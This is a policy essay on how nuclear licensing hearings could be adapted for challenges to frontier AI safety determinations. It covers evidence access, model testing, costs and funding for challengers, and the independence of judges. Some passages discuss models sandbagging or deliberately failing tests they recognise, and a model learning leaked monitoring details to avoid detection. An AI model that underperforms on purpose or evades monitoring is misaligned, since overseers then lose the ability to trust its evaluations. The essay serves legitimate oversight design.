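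Nuclear hearings only partly solve this problem. Petitioners can ask to see some sensitive material before they file, but getting access doesn't guarantee that their contention will be admitted. In 2026 an NRC licensing board considering the proposed Long Mott reactors in Texas rejected a contention involving sensitive information, in a decision that was not public at first. An intervenor can also file a new contention after the deadline if it files promptly and the contention depends on information that was not available before and differs materially from what was.

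An AI board could keep most of the NRC's tests but require less support when the developer alone holds the facts. American courts often let civil plaintiffs allege something "on information and belief" if the defendant has the evidence and other known facts make the allegation plausible. A critic could then allege sandbagging by showing that similar models do it and that the developer's published checks would miss it. The developer could answer with the transcripts. The lower standard would admit some wrong contentions, but the developer could probably dispose of many of them quickly because it would already have the evidence.

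### Three months of review and sixty days to file

In most NRC cases, petitioners have had at least 60 days from the hearing notice to file their contentions. The DeepMind review took about three months, so at the same pace the team would have missed a 60-day deadline. But the review was a part-time project, and two people paid to work full time could do four person-months of work in 60 days.

A petition also needs much less than a full review, because one admissible contention is enough to get a hearing. The six reviewers noticed many of the problems they later developed when they first read the case, before their structured analysis. Those with more experience of AI testing and safety assurance noticed more. An experienced team could probably choose its best objection in the first week or two and spend the rest of the 60 days finding support for it.

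In March the NRC proposed keeping the 60-day filing period for the most complex applications, such as a new reactor without a certified design, while allowing 45 days for licence renewals and most amendments and 30 days for the simplest cases. National Law Review's summary of the final rule doesn't give the filing periods. Four person-months of work would need nearly three full-time people to finish in 45 days, and four to finish in 30. An AI agency that treated each new version of a model as a minor amendment would therefore make a thorough review much harder to finish in time.

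After the filing deadline, the regulations in the eCFR allowed 25 days for answers, seven for the petitioner's reply and, if there was no conference, 45 for the board's decision. A petitioner who used the full 60 days to file would wait about four and a half months from the notice to learn whether a hearing would be held. NRC slides on the March proposal gave a target of about four months or less. DeepMind's safety case, by its own terms, covered Gemini 2.5 Pro and its immediate successors for four months, so under the older timetable it could have expired before a board decided whether to hear the first objection to it.

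## Access to secret evidence

The NRC can let a reactor's opponents read documents withheld from the public if they accept limits on how they use them. Someone contesting an AI safety determination would need similar access, because developers keep most test transcripts and descriptions of safeguards confidential. A challenger may also have to test the model to find out whether the developer's tests missed something.

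### How the NRC keeps a document secret

Under section 2.390 of the NRC's rules, a company that wants the agency to withhold a trade secret must mark the pages and also file a sworn statement by a senior official describing the harm that disclosure would do. The agency considers whether the company has kept the information secret, whether companies usually do, and whether the information is already public. It may still publish a genuine trade secret if the public's right to understand a licensing decision outweighs the need to protect the company's competitive position. If the agency refuses to withhold the document, the company can ask for it back, unless the agency has already based an official decision on it.

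An opponent may be able to read a document that the agency withholds from the public. The agency can let the parties inspect it under a protective order, which gives named people access to confidential evidence on condition that they do not disclose it. They normally sign a non-disclosure undertaking first. When a party offers the document in evidence, the board can close that part of the hearing. If the agency later decides that the information should be public, it also releases the transcript of the closed session.

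Stricter rules apply to Safeguards Information, the unclassified details of guards, alarms and vital equipment that would help someone sabotage a plant or steal nuclear material. To read it, a person must need that particular information for the case, give fingerprints for an FBI criminal records check and pass an NRC background check for trustworthiness. Someone who fails the background check can ask for a review, which can take about 40 days. The reviewing officer can reverse the result only if it was an abuse of discretion. Anyone who breaks the board's order risks civil and criminal penalties. A separate part of the code covers classified evidence and provides for the parties to get security clearances.

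San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace challenged the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant's security plan for stopping armed attackers. In 1977 an NRC appeal board held that intervenors could see the relevant parts of a plant's security plan under a protective order if they had a qualified expert to read it. The dispute went to a closed hearing in 1980. The appeal board found the plan adequate the following year, but the group had been able to contest it without the plan becoming public.

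### Access before and after a contention is admitted

A petitioner may need a confidential document just to write a contention. For applications that contain sensitive material, the NRC often publishes an access procedure with the hearing notice. In the standard version, a would-be petitioner has ten days from the notice to request a document and must explain why the public version is not enough. The NRC staff then have ten days to decide whether the petitioner is likely to have standing and needs the document. If the staff find both, the petitioner signs a non-disclosure agreement and has 25 days from receiving the document to file contentions based on it. A petitioner can challenge a refusal before a judge, and the NRC's code allows an immediate appeal to the Commission.

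Ten days is very little time for a resident who has just heard of the project. An AI critic would find the deadline even harder to meet, because they might first have to read a long system card to find out what it left out.

Once a board admits a contention, the parties no longer need to know which documents to ask for. Section 2.336, as it stood in July 2026, gives the parties 30 days to hand over or list every document they hold that is relevant to the admitted contentions, including documents that hurt their case. They must also name the experts they rely on and supply the analysis behind each opinion. Someone must swear that the disclosure is complete, and the parties must update it every month. If a party claims that a document is privileged or protected, it must list the document and say enough for others to judge the claim. The board can dismiss a contention or even deny the application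 for a continuing failure to disclose.

An intervenor admitted to a hearing on a dispute about floods gets the documents about floods but not those about pumps. For AI, a contention about biological weapons tests would give the intervenor access to the records of those tests but not to those of the cyber tests. This limit protects the developer from a general search of its files, but an intervenor who challenges the wrong test would not see the records of the flawed one.

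The November 2026 rule narrows disclosure. It ends the staff's hearing file and, as National Law Review notes, lets parties leave out non-public drafts and certain internal communications. The NRC proposed the rule partly to make discovery less of a burden for everyone.

Losing the hearing file probably does little harm in a reactor case, because most of its contents are on the public docket. Excluding drafts would do more harm in an AI case. Suppose the first draft of a developer's risk report put a model past a dangerous threshold and the published version put it just short. The draft would be the best place to learn what changed and who changed it. Internal messages might show that half the test runs had crashed, or that a tester had asked for another week and didn't get it. The Byron board refused a licence over similar questions about how people had done their work. An AI statute could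 exclude routine drafts but require developers to disclose any draft or message that records a different conclusion about a threshold.

### What one leaked copy would cost

A protective order deters disclosure through the threat of penalties. How well it protects a piece of AI evidence depends on what happens if someone discloses the evidence anyway.

Trade secrets are the easiest to handle. A developer may want to hide how it trained a model, what data it used or how it built its tests. In software patent cases, the other side's experts often read confidential source code in a supervised room, on a computer with no internet connection. An order with similar terms should usually be enough for an AI hearing. A leak could reduce the developer's lead over competitors, and the loss might be large, but it would be mostly financial and a court can award damages.

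Security details, such as how a developer monitors its AI agents or guards its servers, resemble Safeguards Information. The NRC's combination of background checks, need-to-know limits and criminal penalties would suit them. A leak would help attackers until the developer changed its defences, though changing software is easier than rebuilding a reactor's walls. AI adds an unusual risk, because if a description of the monitoring reached the internet, a later model might learn it in training and use it to avoid detection.

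A protective order is much weaker protection for hazardous biological findings. If a model helped a tester with a difficult step in making a pathogen, the transcript would be strong evidence and also a set of instructions. A leaker could be punished under the order, but readers would still know the instructions, so a single leaked copy could do permanent harm. Hardly anyone in the case needs the instructions, though. Two vetted biologists, one chosen by each side, could read the transcript in a secure room and tell the board how much it would help an attacker. The lawyers could still argue about how often the testers had tried and who had graded the answers.

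Cyber findings usually don't need to stay secret as long. Details of a software flaw lose much of their value to attackers once most users have installed a fix, so a board could keep them in the secure room until then.

Conversations with real users can show whether a model's safeguards work outside the laboratory. But a leak would hurt users who are not parties to the case, some of whom will have told a chatbot about an illness or a crime. In the copyright litigation that the New York Times and others brought against OpenAI, a federal court nevertheless ordered the company to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, under a protective order. A safety hearing would normally need far fewer. A protective order should be enough to protect a small sample that someone has checked for names, though the details of a person's story can still identify them.

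Model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model, should never leave the developer's control, because anyone with a copy can run the model on their own hardware and train the safeguards out of it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence and security think tank the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), describes one such leak. Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Once one copy had leaked, no order could have got the model back. But a challenger hardly ever needs a copy, because it can run its tests on the developer's machines.

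### Reading the evidence and testing the model

Most of the evidence about a reactor consists of documents and calculations. An expert who thinks a company has underestimated a flood can take the company's figures home and redo the calculation. The NRC's formal procedures also let a party enter land to inspect it, but most cases use the simplified procedures, and a proposed reactor can't be inspected because it hasn't been built.

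Records of AI tests show how a model performed with the prompts, tools and number of attempts the developer chose, but can't show what would have happened with better prompts. A critic who suspects that a model has a dangerous skill can point to weak tests, but the convincing evidence would be a new test in which the model displays the skill. The evaluators who investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face breach faced this limit because they could not query the main model involved.

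The challenger may also need a version of the model without safeguards. A released model that refuses every question about nerve agents could contain extensive information about them or none. Testers have to remove the refusals to find out, which matters if criminals might later remove them too. Some developers already provide such versions to outside evaluators, as Charnock and colleagues note. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also commits its signatories to giving independent evaluators access to these versions where appropriate.

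Hurel and colleagues distinguish three levels of access, AL1, AL2 and AL3. Their framework is for evaluators who have the developer's agreement, but the levels can be matched with contentions a challenger might want to prove.

| Level | What the outsider can use | A contention it could help test |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Prompts, answers and basic documentation | The released model's safeguards are easy to get around |
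| AL2, grey-box | Some internal data, such as the probabilities behind each word, further training on the outsider's own data, and fuller documents on training and safety tests | A little more training would take the model past a dangerous threshold |
| AL3, white-box | Weights, internal activity while the model runs, training data and full development records | The model recognised the tests and did badly on purpose |

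A board could grant the lowest level of access needed to settle the admitted contention. Anyone arguing that the public version of a model is easy to trick would get no access to the model's internals, and anyone alleging that the model fails deliberately would have to explain why transcripts were not enough.

Hurel and colleagues rate each kind of access against a list of threats, including theft of the model, tampering, and credentials that still work after the evaluation ends. Even the lowest level, a prompt box, carries some risk, because a user can sometimes copy part of a model's ability by collecting enormous numbers of answers and training another model on them. Permission to change a model's internals, including by further training, gets the worst ratings overall, because an intruder could remove safety features or plant a hidden flaw. The ratings are tentative. They draw on workshops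 and consultations with 39 experts, and some of the threats are still hypothetical. Google, which has an interest in how much access outsiders get, supported the project.

Some of the danger from further training could be avoided in a hearing. The challenger could train a separate copy of the model on the developer's machines, with no connection to the version customers use, and the developer could delete it afterwards. Tampering with that copy would harm nobody else, but the challenger's access would still create a risk of theft. Hurel and colleagues recommend secure environments from which users can't export files, logs of every session, and access that expires automatically.

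Some of their controls would cause trouble in litigation. They assume that the developer and evaluator are cooperating, so they have both review session logs and want evaluators to report dangerous capabilities to the developer within a set number of hours. A developer that could read its opponent's logs could follow the opponent's case as it developed. It might also correct each weakness before the hearing and then argue that the contention was moot. A neutral technician appointed by the board could hold the logs instead and open them to the developer only after a security alarm. If the challenger discovered something dangerous, the developer would still have to be told immediately, but the board could keep the original result in evidence.

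The developer would also have to preserve the exact version in dispute, or the two sides could argue about different models. The technician could confirm that the model in the test room was the one in the application by comparing their cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents that change if anyone alters the file. Hashes would also show whether the developer had tested one version and released another.

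Each side should be able to repeat the other's tests, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. One alarming transcript might be a fluke, but 30 failures in 100 runs would be hard to dismiss.

### What developers black out

Developers already publish redacted risk reports. In October 2025 Anthropic released a report, with some text redacted, on whether its model might sabotage the company's work, and METR reviewed a fuller version. Under Anthropic's safety framework, revised in February 2026, outside reviewers of certain risk reports are to get a version with few or no redactions. The public then has to rely on the reviewer's opinion of the redacted text.

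California's SB 53 lets large developers redact the safety documents it makes them publish, but only as needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years. The law gives outside critics no right to make a judge review the redacted text.

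Under the NRC's procedure, the company asks for secrecy and the agency decides. An AI developer decides for itself what to withhold, and it has an obvious temptation to cut embarrassing passages. For reports by embedded evaluators, Charnock and colleagues propose giving the developer a narrow right to redact sensitive information, while the evaluator keeps editorial control and says whether any redaction matters to the report's conclusions. A licensing board could apply the same test to a safety case. It would read the full text in private, order the developer to restore anything merely unflattering, and tell the public whether the remaining redactions affected the result.

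Redaction also makes contentions harder to support, because petitioners normally have to base them on public documents. If the developer has removed the reasons for a conclusion, a critic can say only that they are missing. An AI agency could let vetted representatives read the redacted passages before the filing deadline, as the NRC does with some sensitive documents, but postpone tests of unreleased versions until a board has admitted a contention. If those tests exposed a different problem, the critic would need permission to file a new contention. The NRC's March 2026 proposal (Federal Register, 2026) would have allowed 30 days from the new information in most cases, as boards usually did already.

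### Could a rival or a foreign state use the process?

A competitor could fund a challenge to learn how a frontier model works. A foreign intelligence service could do the same through a front group, or break into an honest expert's laptop. Developers choose their own contractors and evaluators, but a right to a hearing would make them give access to opponents they had not chosen. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* separates three groups that want access to advanced models: governments, independent evaluators, and the cybersecurity researchers who use them for defence. Intervenors would be a fourth group, and the only one trying to stop the developer.

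Outside access has reportedly already led to a security breach without any lawsuit. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reportedly used access that Anthropic had given a contractor to reach its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, on the day the company began a limited release. But spies have easier ways to obtain secrets than litigation. Hurel and colleagues describe OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, may have copied its models by sending them large numbers of automated queries, which requires only an ordinary account. Prosecutors have also accused a former Google engineer of stealing information about the company's AI computing centres, and he was already an insider. A front group using litigation would have to file in public, prove standing, get a contention admitted and pass a background check before it saw anything valuable.

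American procedure already deals with rivals who litigate to see each other's secrets. When a losing bidder contests a federal contract before the Government Accountability Office, its outside lawyers and consultants can read the winner's confidential proposal under a protective order, but the bidder's executives can't. The lawyers risk professional discipline if they tell their client what they read. An AI board could similarly let a rival company be a party but show the secret evidence only to vetted outside counsel and experts.

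Experts need tighter restrictions than lawyers, because an AI researcher who learns a training method can't unlearn it and may later work for a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest contractual cooling-off periods for embedded evaluators, along with vetting, supervision and limits on what they can take off site. A hearing could use all of these, in a facility where experts worked on the developer's machines and left with only their approved notes. The restrictions would further reduce the small number of available experts. Many of the people best able to test a frontier model work for a developer or hope to, and a two-year ban on joining one would be a lot to ask for a few weeks of testimony.

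Under these arrangements, a resident may also not be allowed to know why their lawyer recommends settling, if the reason is in a secret transcript. The board could reduce this problem by requiring the developer to prepare a summary for clients that leaves out the task itself, such as "the model completed the task in four of fifty attempts".

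## Paying for lawyers and experts

An intervenor in an NRC case pays for its own lawyers and experts, even if it wins. The agency considered changing this in the 1970s but decided against it, and Congress then made the change illegal. If an AI hearing had the same terms, mainly states, companies and groups with rich donors could afford to take part.

### How the NRC came to refuse

In 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission tentatively concluded that it had the power to pay intervenors who could not afford to take part. The Senate's version of the bill that created the NRC would have set up a funding programme, but Congress dropped it. Environmental Law Reporter's *Agency Funding of Indigent Public Interest Intervenors in Administrative Proceedings* (1976) recounts that the committee that removed the programme remarked that nothing in existing law seemed to stop the agency from paying where it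 thought this necessary. Two court rulings in 1975, on making one party pay another's legal fees, left the new NRC less sure of its power, so it put the question to the Comptroller General, who heads the GAO, the federal spending watchdog.

He answered in February 1976 that the NRC could pay, but he stated the condition in two ways. One passage required the agency to find that it could not make its licensing decision without funding the intervenor. Another required only that the intervenor could not afford to take part and that its participation was necessary to represent opposing views adequately. The NRC adopted the stricter version and said it could not imagine a case that would meet it. In November 1976 it refused to start a funding programme.

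Environmental Law Reporter's *NRC Declines to Fund Indigent Participants in Agency Proceedings* (1977) gives the agency's reasons for refusing. The NRC doubted that paid intervenors would contribute much more than unpaid ones already did, because reactor safety was a well-developed field, the rules were comprehensive, and its own staff examined each application in depth. It also expected funding to delay licences and thought it might cost several million dollars. The agency thought it could solve the administrative problems of funding intervenors.

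Supporters answered that the public benefits when an intervenor improves a decision, so the public should share the cost. They also had evidence from inside the NRC, where an appeal board had written that many of the substantial issues before it were "raised in the first instance by an intervenor". Commissioner Victor Gilinsky, who dissented, said that outside challenges had pushed the NRC to act and had tested positions its staff had already taken in public. Neither the board nor Gilinsky offered a count, but both were judging from close experience of the cases.

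The NRC made one exception, asking Congress for $200,000 to fund participants in a rulemaking on plutonium fuel because the issues were unusually broad and novel and the decision would have profound effects. Frontier AI fits that description much better than it fits the agency's picture of ordinary reactor licensing. The science of AI safety is not mature, and no comprehensive set of federal rules governs it. People contesting AI safety determinations would therefore have a fairly good claim to funding under the NRC's 1976 reasoning.

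### The ban, and whether it still applies

For a few years after declining to fund intervenors, the NRC still had the legal power to do so. GAO's *Authority To Provide Financial Assistance to Participants in NRC Proceedings* (1980) dealt with a year in which a House committee had said that the NRC's budget contained no money for intervenors, but Congress had not prohibited the funding by law. Congress added a prohibition in the appropriations act for fiscal 1981, worded so broadly that GAO had to consider whether the NRC could even give intervenors free transcripts of their own hearings.

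Congress repeated the ban in later years and made it permanent in 1992. Section 502 of U.S. Congress' *Public Law 102-377* (1992) bars using money from that act "or subsequent Energy and Water Development Appropriations Acts" to pay the expenses of intervening parties. The ban still applies. It appears in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Costs and fees of parties*, in a version updated through Public Law 119-99, and provisions in the notes are as binding as those in the main text.

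An intervenor can't recover its costs by winning, either. Federal agencies must sometimes pay the legal fees of a party that defeats them, but the U.S. Code's title on *Government Organization and Employees* exempts cases about granting or renewing a licence from this rule. In 1988, however, GAO decided that the NRC could pay court-awarded fees to a party that had successfully challenged one of its rules, because that party was not an intervenor.

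The ban in section 502 applies to money from one appropriations act, whatever the subject of the hearing. An AI agency within the Department of Commerce would get its budget from a different act, so the ban would not cover it. But Congress could add the same ban to that act in any year, which is how the NRC lost its power to pay intervenors.

### What a nuclear challenge costs

In 1976, Environmental Law Reporter put lawyers' fees in a complicated agency case at over $100,000 and the cost of expert witnesses at $40,000 to $50,000. Consumer prices have risen nearly sixfold since then, so the total would be more than $800,000 today.

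The NRC's rough estimate for its hearing rule implies a lower figure, about $577,000 for the average petitioner and $1.8 million for the applicant. That average includes petitioners whom boards turn away early, so a contention that reaches a hearing should cost more. Actual spending is often lower than either figure, because lawyers work at a discount and retired engineers testify for little or nothing. A group that relies on favours can bring only the case its volunteers can support, which may not be the most important one.

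### Three schemes that pay challengers

California's Public Utilities Commission, which sets electricity and gas rates, awards compensation to consumer groups after they have taken part in a case. A group must give notice early in the case that it will claim, and show that covering its own costs would be a significant financial hardship. It must also have made a "substantial contribution", meaning that the commission adopted at least part of its factual, legal or policy argument. The utility pays the award at market hourly rates and recovers the money from its customers. Awards total several million dollars a year.

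The main complaint is that a group must finance its work through the whole case and then wait again for a ruling on its claim. In 2013 the state auditor found that the commission often missed its 75-day deadline for those rulings. The delay favours established organisations that can fund this year's cases with last year's awards. The Alliance for Nuclear Responsibility, a group based near the Diablo Canyon plant, has received such awards. It can be paid to argue before the state commission that the plant costs too much, but the NRC can't pay it to argue that the plant is unsafe.

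New York makes the developer pay in advance. Under Article 10 of its Public Service Law, passed in 2011, the developer of a large power plant pays into a fund when it begins consulting on the project and again when it applies. The first payment is $350 per megawatt, up to $200,000, and the second is $1,000 per megawatt, up to $400,000. The total is $270,000 for a 200-megawatt plant and $600,000 for a 1,000-megawatt plant. Local governments and residents can spend the money on experts and lawyers during the case but not on suing afterwards. Since 2020 most large wind and solar projects have gone through a faster procedure with a similar fund.

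Towns and residents complain that the sums are small. They share one capped fund, with half of the application money reserved for municipalities, while the developer can spend as much as it likes. But the formula has an advantage over California's, because everyone knows at the outset how much money is available and nobody has to win to get it.

Canada's nuclear regulator, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, has funded participants in its hearings since 2011. Individuals, non-profit groups and Indigenous communities can apply if they will bring new, distinctive and relevant information. A review committee from outside the commission's staff recommends the amounts, and the nuclear industry bears most of the cost through its regulatory fees. A typical award is in the tens of thousands of Canadian dollars, and the yearly total is on the order of a million.

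A grant goes further in a Canadian hearing than it would at the NRC because participants have less to do. They file a written submission, may get about ten minutes to speak, and don't cross-examine the company's witnesses. A grant can therefore pay for a good consultant's report, but the consultant can't question a company engineer who disagrees with it. Environmental groups complain about these limits and about money that arrives too late to be of much use.

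### What an AI challenge would cost

Suppose a board admits one contention, that weak testing led a developer to place a model below a danger threshold. The challenger then tests the model on the developer's machines. The hours and prices below are assumptions, except for the first four person-months, which come from the external review of DeepMind's safety case. A person-month is 160 hours, and an expert costs $300 an hour, close to the NRC's figure for petitioners.

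| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the safety case | 4 person-months | $192,000 |
| Designing and running new tests | 4 person-months | $192,000 |
| Expert reports and testimony | 1 person-month | $48,000 |
| Legal work, from petition to decision | 1,000 hours at $400 | $400,000 |
| Computing | 10,000 test runs at $10 | $100,000 |
| Vetting and secure access | Checks on four people at $5,000 each, and $50,000 for a neutral technician | $70,000 |
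| Total | | $1,002,000 |

If a quarter of the legal work comes before admission, a challenger whose contention is not admitted will have spent $292,000 of the total, with the other $710,000 not yet spent.

The review of DeepMind's case gives a lower bound on the expert work, because the team neither ran new tests on the model nor litigated. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes two steps that a challenger with one contention could skip: the team's initial background reading on its method, and a formal exercise in weighing the evidence that produced no directly useful results. But the challenger would have to examine that one point much more closely.

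Expert pay is the least certain assumption. People who can get the most out of a frontier model can earn far more than $300 an hour, and at $600 the total rises to about $1.4 million. Computing costs could also rise quickly if each test is a long task for an AI agent. At $100 a run, with experts still at $300 an hour, the total would be $1.9 million. The board could remove most of the uncertainty about computing costs by requiring the developer to supply the computing, since the developer owns the machines and pays less to use them than a customer would.

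A fund covering many cases would still be fairly cheap. At the NRC's expected rate of 15 challenges a year, nine of them admitted, paying every challenger's costs in full would take about $10.8 million a year, even if all nine went to a hearing.

### Before or after, and from whom

When awards are made after a proceeding ends, nobody gets paid for a frivolous case, and the board knows what the help was worth. But someone has to put up the million dollars first. A group with an even chance of an award would need to receive twice its costs when it won to break even over time, but California pays only for the hours worked.

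The California test would also work badly for AI. A developer that sees it is about to lose might strengthen its safeguards or withdraw the model, leaving no decision to which the challenger had contributed. The Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Buckhannon* (2001), holding that a plaintiff whose lawsuit leads the defendant to change its conduct voluntarily has not "prevailed" and can't collect fees under the usual statutes. An AI law would have to count a change prompted by a contention as a contribution, or the most effective challengers might go unpaid.

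Advance grants reach people who have no savings, but they also fund some bad cases. Somebody has to choose the recipients before seeing their work, and if the agency chooses, it can deny money to its sharpest critics. Ontario partly addressed this problem between 1989 and 1996, when a panel separate from the board hearing the case could order the company behind a project to fund its opponents in advance.

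Splitting the funding at the admission stage could combine the two approaches. A separate panel could give a few competent teams modest grants to read the safety case and file a petition. A challenger would receive a larger budget, for testing and testimony, only after the board had admitted its contention as specific and supported. No group would have to borrow that money in the hope of recovering it by winning. Teams without the first grant could still file at their own expense and be reimbursed if the board admitted one of their contentions.

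Environmental Law Reporter argued in 1976 that general taxes should pay for this, since everyone benefits from a better decision. For AI, a levy on developers seems preferable, because the developer creates the risk and profits from the release. A fee of 0.1% of training cost, similar to New York's charge per megawatt, would raise $1 million from a $1 billion training run. It would have to exempt small developers, and companies would pass some of it on to customers.

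The NRC's budget shows the risk of running such a levy through yearly appropriations. In the 1992 act, Congress expected licensing and other fees to supply $514 million of the agency's $535 million for salaries and expenses. Reactor owners were already funding nearly all of their regulator's budget, but none of the money could go to their opponents because the appropriations act that gave the agency the fees also banned such payments. A levy for AI challengers would be safer in a separate fund that the panel could spend without a yearly vote.

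### Experts who depend on the developers

Funding for experts doesn't help if the qualified ones won't testify. An employee of the developer can't easily appear against it. An outside evaluator may depend on the developer for future contracts or early access to models. An academic may want a job there or rely on its research credits, and a former employee may hold shares that lose value if the release is delayed. Any of them can weaken an intervenor's case without lying, by declining the work or describing a serious flaw in mild language.

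*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) lists the kinds of firm that could check whether a developer follows its own policies, including accountants, consultants, law firms, security auditors and specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. Most of these firms check compliance, but a contention about a model's hidden abilities needs someone who can draw those abilities out. The people who can do this are mainly specialist evaluators, some academics and the developers' own staff.

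More experts are available for other contentions. The team that reviewed DeepMind's case came from City St George's, University of London, and two organisations that work on AI risk, SaferAI and Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce. It found weak premises by using methods from safety engineering, a field whose experts mostly earn their living outside the AI industry.

A strict rule against any tie to the industry would exclude many of the best witnesses. It would also apply only to challengers' experts, since the developer's experts are on its payroll and a board takes that into account. The same approach should work for challengers' experts if they disclose their income, shares and job negotiations from the last few years. An expert with a current tie to the developer in the case should not act for the challenger, who might unknowingly get a half-hearted witness. An expert with ties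 to a rival developer poses a different problem, because they have a reason to exaggerate.

Disclosure wouldn't remove experts' fear of testifying, so the law would also have to reduce what they stand to lose. It could void contract terms that punish testimony and forbid developers from cutting off an evaluator's access because the evaluator had appeared for a challenger. The second rule would be hard to enforce, because a developer could give another reason for not renewing a contract. Steady income from another source would probably help more. The levy could pay five specialists to work only for challengers. At $400,000 a year each, including overheads, this would cost $2 million a year. The specialists could take part in several cases a year and wouldn't need the developers' business.

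## Who decides, and by what standard

In 1984 a licensing board refused the Byron nuclear plant a licence without finding it unsafe. It could do so because the law put the burden of proof on the utility, the judges could follow the evidence about contractors' inspectors, and published rules set out what a quality-assurance programme had to achieve. An AI board would need equivalents of all three, and the rules would be the hardest to supply.

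### Three judges from a standing panel

Licensing boards combine legal and technical judges because of section 191 of the Atomic Energy Act, which requires one member qualified to run administrative proceedings and lets the Commission choose the other two for the expertise the case needs. The Commission may appoint members from private life, its own staff, or another federal agency.

Board members come from a standing panel that includes lawyers, nuclear physicists, engineers, chemists, environmentalists and economists, according to the NRC's volume of decisions for the first half of 2025. The volume lists 19 judges, nine of them full-time. The chair of the Oconee board was a part-time member who sat with two full-time technical judges. If a board needs more expertise, the rules in the eCFR let it appoint "technical interrogators" from the panel. They study the written testimony and take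 the lead in questioning witnesses in their field.

The applicant, the intervenor, and agency employees who investigate or litigate a disputed issue may not privately advise the judges on that issue. A party that thinks a judge is biased can ask the judge to step down, and if the judge refuses, the Commission decides. The board in a reactor case needs the Commission's approval to examine a serious safety problem that no party has raised.

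The losing side has 25 days to ask the Commission to review a licensing board's decision. Until 1991 a separate appeal board heard such cases first, as it did for Byron. The Commission now receives these requests directly and can decline them. If it takes a case, it can adopt, change or set aside the licensing board's findings. A decision in favour of a licence normally takes effect at once, so a reactor can get its licence while an appeal is pending.

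The federal appeals courts that review the NRC's final orders defer heavily to the agency on scientific questions. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court said courts should generally be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. A finding about what a new AI model might do would be such a prediction, so the board would probably be the last independent body to examine the technical evidence closely.

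### What each side must prove

Section 2.325 of the NRC's regulations gives the applicant the burden of proof unless the board orders otherwise. Under NRC case law, however, the intervenor must first produce enough evidence to win on its contention if nobody answered. The applicant must then rebut that evidence.

At the earlier admission stage, the burden is on the petitioner. The Oconee board noted that judges may not supply support that a petition lacks, and that an expert's bare conclusion doesn't count as support. It also cited a 2012 Commission ruling that a contention must identify a deficiency in an analysis and can't just suggest another way of doing it. Under that rule, it probably wouldn't be enough for an AI critic to say that the developer should have used better prompts. The critic would have to show that better prompts change the result, or explain why the test can't support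 the developer's conclusion without them.

The final question in a reactor case is whether there is reasonable assurance of adequate protection. Neither term has a numerical definition. A federal appeals court held in 1987 that adequate protection doesn't mean zero risk, and that the NRC may not consider cost when deciding what adequate protection requires. In a case about the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey, citizens' groups argued that reasonable assurance about a corroded steel shell should mean 95% confidence. In 2009 the Commission refused to equate reasonable assurance with any percentage, saying that it rests on technical judgement and compliance with the regulations.

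The applicant only has to persuade the board that its position is more likely right than wrong. Much of the caution is in the regulations rather than in this standard of proof. One long-standing rule, for example, limits the calculated temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel to 2,200°F if the reactor loses its coolant. A board can check whether the applicant did the calculation properly without having to decide what temperature is safe. If an AI board used the same standard of proof without such limits, it could approve a model that it thought only slightly more likely than not to be safe.

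### Judges and staff under one Commission

The Commission appoints the judges, directs the staff who appear before them, and hears appeals from their decisions. Anti-nuclear groups already doubted that such an agency could be impartial, and since May 2025 it has also been under presidential orders to speed up.

According to the NRC's March 2026 proposal, Executive Order 14300 gives the agency 18 months to make a final decision on a new reactor. The order also requires the NRC to consider the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety in licensing decisions. Three weeks after signing the order, President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a commissioner who had chaired the NRC until that January.

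The ban on private advice doesn't fully resolve this concern. Commissioners can still discuss priorities, schedules and resources with the staff, as long as nobody connects the discussion with the outcome of a pending case. Judges can also read an executive order, and part-time judges may hope for another assignment. The strain on the staff makes the judges' independence more important. FedScoop reports that at a congressional hearing in May, senators raised the possibility of "skipped steps" in licensing, and Commissioner Bradley Crowell said that interns and fellows would replace the experienced people who had left.

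The NRC replies that Congress provided for the boards, that they are independent, and that their members can concentrate on judging. Independent legal and technical judges would still preside under the March proposal, according to the American Nuclear Society's summary, and the NRC promised in its announcement to preserve due process. The Vanguard USA reports that, according to the agency, the final rule changes neither its licensing standards nor its duty to evaluate safety independently. The rule also expands the boards' work to include disputes over licence transfers, which the Commission used to hear itself, according to National Law Review.

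The boards have sometimes defied an administration. In 2010 a board refused to let the Department of Energy withdraw its application for a nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, a project President Obama wanted to abandon. The Commission split evenly on whether to overturn the board, so the ruling stood. But the Commission told the board to wind up its work because money was running out, and the case stopped.

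Yucca Mountain suggests that judges can be independent while their superiors still control what happens after they rule. An AI law could put the judges in a separate agency. For example, when the Department of Labor penalizes an employer for a workplace safety violation, the employer can contest the penalty before a review commission outside the department. But a president can leave a small agency's seats empty. The workplace safety commission lost its quorum in April 2023 and went more than two years without one.

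### Where AI judges could come from

The NRC's March proposal allowed 3,450 hours per challenged case for boards and appeal staff. An AI agency with the same 15 challenges a year would need 51,750 hours, or about 29 people, including lawyers and clerks, working 1,800 hours each. If technical judges did a third of the work, the agency would need about ten of them full-time.

The mix below is a guess at how an agency could fill those ten posts.

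| Source | Full-time posts | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| National laboratories and other federal agencies | 4 | Some already test models in partnership with developers |
| Universities (nine people at a third of their time) | 3 | Grants and computing credits from developers |
| Statistics, computer security, biosecurity and safety engineering | 2 | Less experience with frontier models |
| Former developer employees, after a waiting period and the sale of their shares | 1 | Loyalty to old colleagues, or hopes of going back |

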